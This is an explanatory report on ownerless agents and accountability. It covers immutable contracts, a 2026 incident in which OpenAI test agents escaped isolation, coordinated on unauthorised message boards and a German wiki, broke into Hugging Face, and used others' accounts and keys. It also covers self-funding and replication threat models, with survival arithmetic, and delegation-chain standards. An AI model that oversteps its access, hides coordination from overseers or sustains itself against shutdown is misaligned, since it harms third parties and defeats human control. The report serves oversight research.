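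When nobody has a key, a rescuer usually has to exploit the flaw before a thief does. Rekt relays a question from the security firm TrustSec about what an honest researcher should do then. Publishing the flaw would alert thieves. A quiet rescue could break the law, and programs that watch for profitable transactions might copy it and take the money first. If the researcher does nothing, the next person to find the flaw may steal the money.

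### The case for giving up the keys

Users of a contract with an upgrade key have to trust whoever holds the key. The holder, or a thief who stole the key, could replace the code with a version that sends them every deposit. A government could also order the holder to freeze someone's money. Once the key is gone, users can read the code and know that it will stay the same. The maker can no longer seize a balance or turn a user away, even if ordered to. Removing the key also matters legally, as the American rulings on the cryptocurrency-mixing service Tornado Cash show.

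The losses in the table also support this argument. At Aevo, the thief got in through the controls for upgrading old vaults. At Rari Capital, a thief took over the shared keys of a project that had already shut down. Someone must guard the key to a retired contract for as long as the contract holds money, and a company that has dissolved or lost its staff may be unable to do so. Parity's library would also have been safe without an owner role for a stranger to claim.

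OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* draws the opposite lesson from Parity, that an upgrade system could have switched the wallets to a working library. OpenZeppelin was developing such a system, but it is right about the wallets. Immutability would also have worked. It protects users from whoever might control the contract in future, but they still have to trust the competence of the people who wrote it. An upgrade key protects users from mistakes those people have already made.

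Immutability also protects contracts that most people would want to stop. Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) describes ransomware called DeadLock that keeps its server addresses in contracts on Polygon so that police can't take them down. Aeternum also keeps its commands in Polygon contracts.

Developers can keep partial control of a contract. A compulsory delay on upgrades gives users time to leave, but it also holds up urgent repairs. Developers can also keep a key that only pauses the contract, but a pause stops withdrawals too unless the code exempts them. After the Aztec thefts, an online investigator known as Specter argued that a team should withdraw the funds from a disused contract and shut it down. That would have left nothing to steal, but a company that can withdraw its users' money can also take it, and Aztec Labs had given up that power.

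## AI agents that act unseen or pay their own way

Unlike Aztec Labs, which chose to give up its power to stop its contracts, OpenAI kept its power over the AI agents it was testing in the spring and summer of 2026. But for weeks, the people who could have stopped them did not know what the agents were doing. The agents got around restrictions meant to isolate them and used systems that belonged to others. They had a principal throughout, but the people who had to deal with them could not tell who it was.

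### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 11 and 12 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for answers elsewhere.

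The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses a message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
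| 5–8 July | OpenAI responds to an outage that the agents caused and rebuilds the affected service | OpenAI's security team, which does not yet see the wider problem |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No one at OpenAI who connects it with the test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping test runs | OpenAI's security team |
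| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | OpenAI, which then tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who owned the agents. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its 21 July statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own servers before the two companies spoke. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out. They kept running, and between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Only OpenAI could shut them down, which it did by ending the test runs and locking away the research model.

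One department of a large principal may also know something that another doesn't. The team that noticed the message board in May was not the one that handled the outage in July. The July rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the tests resumed and the agents had a new board by 8 July. Each agent ran only until its own task ended, but it left notes that let other agents continue its work, so ending a single run would have achieved little while the board remained.

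OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is generous, because the company improved the software after studying the incident. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

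Most of this account comes from OpenAI, the agents' principal. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review. Three investigators spent a few days at its offices and reviewed roughly the week of the break-in.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers, hosted in Graz, Austria, that anyone could edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents wrote about 18,000 posts on six wikis, more than 15,000 of them on DseWiki. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, explains that the agents had timed research tasks and that later groups received the same questions as earlier ones.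 Later agents could therefore use the answers that earlier ones had posted.

A moderator cleaned up the wiki by hand every evening for weeks. At the peak, the moderator could delete about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) reports that when the deletions began, the agents put backup copies on other pages. The agents also replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and someone had to restore it each time. On 4 September, Helmut Leitner, who runs the site, announced that editing, which had been open for 25 years, would now require a password from him.

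The moderator had clearly detected the agents' activity by June, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, wrote that it went undetected until late August. Outsiders did not work out whose agents they were until August.

Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, based its attribution on four kinds of evidence:

- Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
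- The edits came faster than a person could plausibly have made them.
- About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses.
- The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki.

None of this evidence would settle the matter alone. Anyone can use OpenAI's name as a username, and Microsoft rents Azure servers to many customers. The last item is the most persuasive, but it is still circumstantial. Confirmation came when people familiar with the matter spoke to Reuters and OpenAI then acknowledged the incident. The identification therefore depended on agents that did little to hide their origin and on a principal that eventually admitted the connection.

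According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. The company denied that its lawyers had advised against an investigation. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish its own. Nolan notes that no American law required disclosure. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when.

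Searchers soon found traces on other sites. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of sites at more than 20 by 10 September, and quotes Reuters, which described the behaviour as in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking. Agents made almost 30 edits to one of the sites, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents also used other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI website. Records of such requests would point first to the key's owner, who was not involved.

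Volunteers could read the agents' posts on these sites but usually could not tell who had been running the agents, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and some of it may have come from other companies' agents. WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) reports that in October Wikipedia's operator also found signs that OpenAI's agents had edited wiki entries and sharply increased traffic.

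### What an agent needs to support itself

No matter how far OpenAI's agents reached, their models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and paid for, so they stopped when the company acted. An agent that paid for its own computing would remove that safeguard.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and spends the resources it needs and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. It must work without real-time oversight, finance itself without a fixed human sponsor, be able to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and be able to change its methods when conditions change. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

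| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | Ending the process or withdrawing its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least its running costs | Closing its host or account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Rent other servers, start copies there and pass on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
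| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and adopt changes to its own strategy and code | Probably nothing that one organisation can do alone |

OpenAI's agents were at level 1, despite their skill. To reach level 2, an agent needs a way to hold money, which is awkward for software with no legal identity. Banks check who their customers are, but any person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it. Some services already sell access to AI models and servers for cryptocurrency, so an agent could earn, save and spend without a bank account.

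At level 3, someone has to decide who receives the copies' earnings. Each copy could keep its own, all of them could share a wallet with their creator, or each could send the creator a share of its surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the creator to appear first because they give people a reason to build such agents. Those arrangements also create payment records that might lead to a principal, but no such records would exist if someone released an agent as an experiment and wanted nothing back.

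Qu and colleagues consider only agents that keep the goal their developer gave them, such as earning money. An agent could become self-sovereign without having independence as a goal if its developer gave it an ordinary commercial goal and then lost interest.

### Spore.fun's agents

Spore.fun, a public experiment launched in 2024, has AI agents that hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successors. They run on a blockchain that uses protected hardware, which can keep an agent's secret key hidden even from the person who deployed the agent.

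Hu and Fangting summarise a study of these agents. Under market pressure, some lineages survived and others died out. Agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and descendants came to behave differently from their ancestors. Exposure to social media also made the agents' ideological views diverge, without anyone reprogramming them. Owners who return after an absence might therefore find descendants that differ considerably from the agents they approved.

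Spore.fun is weaker evidence that agents can support themselves financially. Qu and colleagues point out that most projects of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually "meme coins", tokens whose value rests largely on popularity. A change in one platform's rules could end that income. Buyers are also partly paying for the novelty of an agent with a wallet, which would fade as such agents became common.

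### How long the money lasts

An agent with savings *W* that spends *c* a day and earns *r* a day loses *c* − *r* a day. If *r* is less than *c*, it lasts

*W* / (*c* − *r*) days.

If *r* is at least *c*, the agent lasts indefinitely. The cost *c* includes running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts.

The Chinese AI company MiniMax has reported that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $24 a day. Suppose everything else costs another $6 a day, so that the daily cost *c* is $30, and the agent starts with $900.

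| Income per day | How long $900 lasts |
|---|---|
| $0 | 30 days |
| $15 | 60 days |
| $25 | 180 days |
| $29 | 900 days |
| $30 or more | Indefinitely |

The first $15 of daily income adds only a month to the agent's running time, whereas the step from $25 to $29 adds almost two years. An agent that earns slightly less than it spends can therefore keep running long after its principal has lost interest. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, $28.57 a day, the agent in the example would last 630 days. But the figure comes from a LinkedIn post about a single week, and income from mass-produced blog posts could easily fall once others copied the idea.

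Real income also varies, and a run of bad days can bankrupt an agent that earns enough on average. If an agent has savings *W*, an average daily surplus *m* and a standard deviation *s* in its daily result, its chance of ever running out of money is about e^(−2*mW*/*s*²). With savings of $900, a surplus of $2 and a standard deviation of $60, that is e^(−1), or about 37%. An agent whose income only equals its costs on average will eventually run out. An agent can improve its chances by saving more, or by running only when it has paying work. It can also resume after bankruptcy if someone sends it money, as Hu and Fangting observed of agents on a blockchain.

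An agent that copies itself can continue through its other copies when some fail. For this to last, according to Qu and colleagues, new copies must start faster than existing ones can be taken down. Suppose each copy starts another every 20 days on average. The population shrinks if a typical copy survives for 10 days, but doubles about every 28 days if it survives for 40.

A population of copies that grows on average can still die out. In the simplest mathematical model of such a population, a line that begins with one copy dies out with a probability equal to the takedown rate divided by the starting rate. Here that is (1/40) / (1/20), or one half. A line that begins with ten copies dies out about one time in a thousand. Removing the first few copies is therefore far more likely to end the line than removing the same number later.

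### What agents have managed so far

In 2024, METR set out a threat model for rogue replication, in which AI agents escape human control, earn money (often through fraud), and use it to buy computing power for more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale if models became capable enough.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately tested the skills a model would need to replicate by itself: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), acquiring computing power and money, and staying in operation. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true of 9 groups. Models could rent servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled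 with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that they could not yet replicate by themselves in the real world.

Those results come from models that are now well out of date. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of what agents could do in 2026, though nobody designed it as a test of replication. The agents took control of a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal, used it as a base, and ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also found that they had used four people's accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. An agent that can take computing power this way does not have to pay for it, at least until the owner notices.

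OpenAI reported no case in which an agent copied its own model's weights to an outside server. Without the weights or a paid connection to another model, the programs that the agents left on outside servers could not have reasoned. An agent that paid its own bills also could not have afforded much of what the agents behind the incident did. OpenAI, which paid for all of their reasoning, found that they used an exceptionally large amount of it. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they already had the right answer, because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The agents also sometimes got in each other's way.

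Earning money from honest work looked much harder for agents than breaking into servers. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that used real freelance projects, the best agents completed only about 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Newer models can work reliably for much longer, so that figure is probably too low today. Qu and colleagues add that no good benchmark measures an agent's income and costs together. An agent might complete a job and still lose money on it. They also regard safe self-modification as unsolved, because an agent that changes its own instructions or memory can lose abilities.

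### Would ownerless agents last?

An agent with no owner would struggle to compete with company-owned agents selling the same work. Companies can sign contracts, use banks, buy computing power in bulk and fix an agent that breaks. As more agents offer the same service, its price should fall towards the cost of providing it. An ownerless agent with higher costs would then lose money on every job.

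That argument applies mainly to honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may discover that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended this. Respectable companies stay out of that market, so agents there face less competition from well-supported rivals. Xiao and colleagues' search for flaws in smart contracts only just covered its costs in late 2025, assuming the searcher would steal the money. If competition drives out most ownerless agents, a disproportionate share of those that remain may be harmful.

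The other obstacle is that a model provider can close the agent's account, or a cloud company can delete its server. An agent that runs an openly available model avoids the first problem, though it is usually less capable, and spreading copies among several cloud companies reduces the second. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects how common such agents are, but not whether they exist. However, if providers remove copies faster than new ones start, the population dies out, even if they never find every copy at once.

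Qu and colleagues also argue that rare systems can still do disproportionate harm, as early malware did. The Mozi botnet is evidence that a population can persist without a maintainer. But Mozi's program is small enough to run unnoticed on a router, whereas a capable AI model needs expensive hardware whose owner is likely to notice the load.

The July break-in, which involved about 700 agents, gives some idea of how large a dangerous population would have to be. At the example's $30 a day each, those agents would have cost $21,000 a day, or nearly $7.7 million a year, and their heavy use of reasoning would have raised the true figure. Selling blog posts is unlikely to support that many agents, though fraud or stolen computing power might. A small ownerless population therefore seems much more likely to last than a large one. Whether a small one could do serious harm depends mostly on the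 ability of the models it can afford, and cheap models are improving.

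## Recording who answers for each agent

The moderator who deleted agents' posts from DseWiki every evening could see usernames and internet addresses, but neither proved who was running the agents. An ownership chain is a set of records meant to prove this. It consists of an identifier for each agent, a signed grant from whoever started the agent, and a path from grant to grant back to a person or organisation. The chain helps only where agents carry it and other systems check for it, so it would not have helped on a wiki that accepted anonymous edits.

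### Identifiers and grants

Millions of people may be using the same model, so its name does little to identify who answers for an action. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as one chat session, much as a registration number identifies a single Boeing 747. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and could come with an "agent card" of further information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator act against one program without stopping the rest.

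*AICID* (2026) is a small working prototype of a register of AI systems that contribute to scientific work. Each public record lists the agent's name, type, model version, publications and linked human operator.

An operator's name in a register does not show what that person allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists three things an outside service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person gave it the necessary permissions. The paper's delegation credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the person, and cryptographic signatures. The person's identity could come from an email account, an employer's login system or a stronger form of digital identification.

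An agent's properties matter as well as its permissions. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do whatever a doctor can. The agent cannot process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone. A credential that listed this limitation would have let the portal flag the video for a person to review.

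### A delegation with three links

Suppose the wholesaler's analyst had given the purchasing agent a credential of this kind. The agent starts the stock checker, which starts a short-lived query agent to ask one supplier about one product. Each agent has a private key, which it uses to sign, and a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. Each token contains its recipient's identifier and public key, as well as the following:

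| Token | Signed by | Recipient | Permissions | Limit on paid lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst, through the company's login system | Purchasing agent | Read prices and stock at 40 suppliers; draft orders | $500 |
| 2 | Purchasing agent | Stock checker | Read stock at 40 suppliers | $100 |
| 3 | Stock checker | Query agent | Read stock of one product at one supplier | $2 |

The query agent presents all three tokens to the supplier, whose server can then make four checks.

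1. It sends the query agent a random number to sign. A correct signature shows that the agent holds the private key that belongs with token 3, so a thief who had copied only the tokens would fail.
2. It checks the signature on token 3 with the stock checker's public key, which is in token 2. It checks token 2 with the purchasing agent's key, which is in token 1, and token 1 with a key that the company publishes.
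3. It confirms that each token grants nothing that the token above it lacks.
4. It confirms that the request falls within token 3.

If the supplier trusts the company's published key, it can trace the request to the company and a specific employee. It still doesn't know whether the analyst wanted this particular lookup or still works there. The signature proves only that someone signed, and it remains mathematically valid after that person has left or died.

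### What current standards cover

Most of the parts already exist in OAuth, the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may read someone's calendar. An authorisation server issues the tokens. A 2020 extension, RFC 8693, lets a token list a series of actors, so it can show that the query agent acted for the stock checker and the stock checker for the purchasing agent. But according to *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*, an article by WorkOS, which sells login software, the standard requires services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request.

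*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two more gaps. The list names each actor but not the limits set at each step, and the authorisation server writes the list without a signature from the delegating agent. The supplier would see that the stock checker was involved, but not that the stock checker had restricted the query agent to one product. The draft would add a field for the missing information. It is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires on 8 December 2026.

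*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself an IETF draft, reports that several dozen drafts now address some part of the problem, and that the OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its remit in June. It adds that no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that has advanced further, applies existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. An IETF working group had adopted it by September. Its authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta.

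Other bodies are at an earlier stage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, lists agents that delegate to other agents, and agents that serve several users, among the problems still to solve. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's November 2026 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST still asks for comments on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration would be useful. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) The supplier in the example therefore has no common standard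 to rely on yet.

### The narrowing rule

The supplier's third check enforces the narrowing rule, that a child's permissions must be a subset of its parent's. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions in the three tokens, then

*P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁

The rule stops an agent from gaining authority by starting a child agent with more authority than its own, but it does not ensure that the first grant of authority is sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that an AI model may choose the scope of that grant, and that cryptography only prevents later steps from widening it.

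The rule also does not limit the total that an agent's children can spend. The purchasing agent could start ten stock checkers with $100 each. Each budget would be within the parent's $500, but together the stock checkers could spend $1,000. To prevent this, a parent has to divide its budget among its children, so that money it gives to one is no longer available to the others.

*InterSAGE*, a 2026 design for agents that deal with each other across organisations, enforces the subset rule when it issues credentials. As Zou, Guo and colleagues describe it, each agent has an identity card, signed by a central registry, that states the most the agent may ever do. The card also ties the agent to its developer, its code, the person operating it and the setting it runs in. Agents cannot copy their own private keys, because a trusted program called the kernel holds them.

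When a parent wants to start a child, the kernel traces the parent's card back to the registry. It refuses any permission that the parent lacks, and it refuses the whole request if the chain would become too long. The child gets its own key and a card that expires no later than the parent's. If someone later edits a policy and mistakenly allows every tool, the agent's authority does not widen, because the limit is in the signed card. A child must belong to the same organisation as its parent. Agents from different organisations instead open a joint session, which allows only what both cards permit.

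Zou and colleagues argue that these properties hold if the registry is honest and the kernel is intact. They leave formal proofs, speed measurements and test attacks to later work, so *InterSAGE* is best read as a detailed proposal. They also acknowledge that it would be catastrophic if an attacker took over the registry, because every card depends on it.

Amazon's L3M is a working system for running agents. Eisenach, George and colleagues (*L3M*, 2026) wrote it in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove theorems about their code, and proved some of its properties. A ledger records every agent, its parent and its grants. Each agent's name begins with its parent's name, so alice/main/worker is a child of alice/main. The first grant comes from a human, and no agent can grant anything to itself.

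L3M handles budgets by lending. A budget is a number of calls to an AI model. A parent with 100 calls that lends 60 to one child and 30 to another has 10 left, and the system refuses if it then tries to lend 20 to a third. For any round of lending,

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *r* ≤ *L*

where each *c* is a child's loan, *r* is what the parent has left to spend and *L* is the parent's own limit. When a child retires, its loan goes back to the parent.

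An agent's permission to start children has three levels. An agent at "off" can start none. An agent at "drive" can start only children that end when the call that started them returns, which is the rule of structured concurrency applied to agents. Only an agent at "persist" can start children that keep running after the call returns. A purchasing agent at "drive" could have used a stock checker but could not have left it running.

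Eisenach and colleagues proved that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's at the moment the child starts. They also proved by counterexample that this rule does not hold across the whole tree. A child receives access to its parent's own branches of work, which the parent's recorded grant doesn't list, so the child can have access that the root's grant lacks. They therefore proved a looser bound that includes this extra access. That bound does not cover permissions that a human adds later, and the budget proof covers one round of lending but not later loans and repayments. None of the guarantees apply to an agent with unrestricted command-line access.

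To measure how much work L3M's restrictions prevent, Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks. With a command line, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. With only tools whose effects it could undo or limit in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, solved 59.5% with its permission checks turned off. L3M's developers had not yet tuned it, so its restrictions may not explain the whole gap. None of the experiments tested what happens to a tree of agents when its human owner disappears.

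L3M records grants in an organisation's own ledger, so an outside supplier would have no way to check them. *InterSAGE* is meant to give outsiders proof of a grant, but its guarantees have had much less scrutiny than L3M's.

### How chains fail

A valid chain can still lose the reason for a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how this happens. A main agent summarises a person's task and passes part of the summary to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person. Signed tokens can restore the person's name, but ordinary permissions such as "read files" don't show which task the files are for. Someone who finds the stock checker a year later could trace it to the analyst and still not know whether the company needs it.

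Shared credentials, such as Anthropic's workspace keys, break a chain earlier, because a service can record only the key and not which agent used it. The problem is worst with agents that an organisation's staff run without registering, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents. They warn that burdensome rules encourage shadow agents, and recommend making registration easier than avoiding it.

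An agent can have more than one parent, as when the sales department also starts giving tasks to the analyst's stock checker. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design called VERA, which lets such an agent keep its access while at least one independent path of authority remains valid. This protects the sales department's work if the analyst leaves, but the department may then be the only party answering for an agent it thought it was borrowing. The agent might also combine the two grants, for instance by reading confidential prices under one and sending emails under the other. Recording which path authorised each action would help investigators, but preventing the combination would require the system to check the two grants together.

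Finally, the person at the top of the chain may have died. *InterSAGE* ties each card to a human operator, and only the operator or the registry's administrator can cancel it early. If the operator dies, the card stays valid until it expires or the administrator hears of the death and cancels it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority each time it acts, against the same up-to-date record that an organisation keeps for its human delegates. If the company removes the analyst from that record, the agent's next request should fail, even though the analyst's signature is still genuine.

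### Backup owners in companies

Stopping an agent when its owner leaves is safe only if nobody needs the agent. Otherwise, the company has to name a new owner. Microsoft advised adding a co-owner to office routines that had no owner, but it is better to add one before the first owner leaves, while someone can still explain what the routine does. Two owners on the same project give little protection if the company closes the project, so the co-owner should probably come from the team that depends on the agent's work or the team that pays for it.

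The backup owner also needs enough information to take over. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a registration record include the agent's owner, business purpose, permitted tools and data sources, whether it can create sub-agents, and which actions need human approval. They distinguish between registered, active, suspended and retired agents. Suspension suits an agent whose owner has just left, because it stops the agent without destroying the evidence of what it did.

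Automatically transferring agents to the owner's manager can produce an owner in name only, because a manager who inherits 40 agents in one afternoon is unlikely to examine them all. It would be better for the new owner to accept each agent explicitly, and for the company to suspend any agent that nobody accepts by a deadline. Some suspensions will interrupt useful work, so an agent that handles payroll or safety alarms needs an agreed backup from the start.

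None of this helps if the whole company disappears, or if the agent belongs to a private person.

### The inheritance game

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* presents a fictional 2035 standard for agents on a blockchain, where there may be no employer to name a successor. Hu and Fangting see three choices when an owner dies: terminate the agent, set it free or pass it on. Their standard requires passing it on, because termination may be impossible and nobody would answer for a freed agent. They tested the idea over six moves in dialogue with language models, playing both the standard's designers and its attackers.

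1. An owner sets up an agent that earns its own running costs and sends the owner the surplus. Whoever holds the secret key owns the agent.
2. The owner dies. The family has a death certificate and a court order, but the blockchain recognises neither, and the agent keeps trading.
3. The designers require every agent to have a human owner, or a community body, and a named heir. Once a death registry confirms the death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent goes to a common pool.
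4. Attackers turn to the death registry. They bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agents. They suppress news of a real death, so that whoever has the dead owner's keys keeps collecting the income. Worst of all, an automatic transfer on death rewards anyone who stands to gain for killing the owner.
5. The designers require several independent witnesses who lose money if they lie. They delay each transfer so that a living owner can object, and tighten the checks that an heir is human. Each fix brings back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that the blockchain was built to do without.
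6. An agent obeys every rule on paper. It sets up an empty community body, buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names the resulting fictitious person as its heir. When its owner dies, the agent inherits itself.

Hu and Fangting conclude that the game has no stable end, because the designers can only respond with a stricter identity check, which a more capable agent may also pass. The game's weakest assumption is that every check must be automatic. A registrar who had to meet the heir in person, and could send bailiffs to the heir's home, would be much harder to deceive. An agent could still pay a real person to act as its owner, as fraudsters do with company directors, but that person could be sued.

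Ordinary wills and life insurance create a motive for murder too, but many legal systems bar a killer from inheriting, and an automatic transfer would need some way to pause for an investigation. A longer objection period in the fifth move also leaves the agent without an owner for longer, and in this design it keeps trading while people argue over who inherits it. Suspending the agent during that period would solve this, if its contract allowed suspension.

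Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir may refuse an agent, and what would happen to the agent if the heir did. They acknowledge that nobody can force a blockchain agent to adopt the standard. The standard would therefore be most useful to owners who want a successor and might otherwise die or lose their keys without arranging one. For ordinary tokens, Ethereum developers have already proposed a standard, ERC-7878, which lets an owner record a will and appoint executors.

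Hu's second speculative design of August 2026 has no human heir. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine an agent that starts because its principal has died and carries out the principal's wishes indefinitely. Anyone may report the death by putting down a deposit. Stronger evidence of death shortens the period for challenges, and any authenticated sign of life from the principal cancels the process. That last rule would also suit the inheritance standard, because transferring agents late does less harm than taking them from someone who is alive.

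Hu and Long built a website where people draft such wills in an interview with an AI and rehearse the results, but the site never activates an agent. One early participant wanted an agent to keep retouching their social media photos forever. If the design were implemented, no relative or court could override the agent, and only a method the principal had approved in advance could end it. The design would deliberately create an ownerless process. Hu and Long note that this would take away survivors' ability to refuse the principal's wishes, as Max Brod did when his friend Kafka asked him to burn his manuscripts. *The Trial* survives because Brod refused.

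### The privacy objection

A register that links every agent to a person could reveal a great deal about that person. People use agents to ask about illnesses, look for jobs and manage money. Anyone who could match an agent's identifier to its owner could follow these activities across services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. In *InterSAGE*, an agent currently shows its full identity card to every agent it negotiates with.

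One response is to register fewer agents. Chan thinks identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts real people. Another is to reveal less information. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes attaching identifiers only to some outputs and showing them only to certain parties. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life, which would also let a service refuse to use work information in a private context, or the reverse. Zou and colleagues hope to add zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an agent prove cryptographically that it has a permission without revealing its full identity.

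An owner's name can be hidden from the supplier but available to others. Car number plates work this way. A passer-by cannot tell who owns a car, but the police can look it up. An agent register could similarly release a name only after a complaint or a court order. However, someone would have to hold the full list, keep it up to date and protect it, and a single breach would expose everyone on it. Surapani and colleagues list how much of a chain to show each service among the unsolved problems.

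Another limit of registration is that people who build agents to evade control won't register them. It can still let a bank or cloud provider turn away agents that have no verifiable owner. The case for requiring it is therefore strongest for agents that spend money, contact strangers or start other long-lived agents, and weak for a program that only sorts its owner's files.

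## Time limits, leases and heartbeats

An ownership record helps only when someone looks at it. If nobody at the wholesaler notices that the stock checker has lost its owner, the analyst's name in a register will not stop it. A time limit ends the process on a set date unless someone extends it, so nobody has to find the process, work out whose it was or hear that its owner has left.

Engineers call the fixed period a time-to-live, or TTL. A TTL alone suits only work of known length, because it stops a process even if the owner is still there. Nelson's expiration treatment had this drawback. A lease avoids it because the holder or the grantor can renew the lease before it expires.

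### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method to keep workstations' copies of files consistent with the originals on a central server. A local copy saves the workstation from contacting the server each time it needs the file, but the copy goes out of date if someone changes the original.

1. A workstation fetches a file and receives a lease on it, for example for ten seconds.
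2. During those ten seconds, the workstation can use its copy without asking, because the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval.
3. When someone wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder to approve.
4. If a leaseholder does not answer, the server waits until that lease has run out and then makes the change.

The server doesn't detect whether the unresponsive workstation crashed or lost its connection, and it doesn't need to. If the server itself crashes, it only has to restart, look up the longest lease it ever granted, and wait that long.

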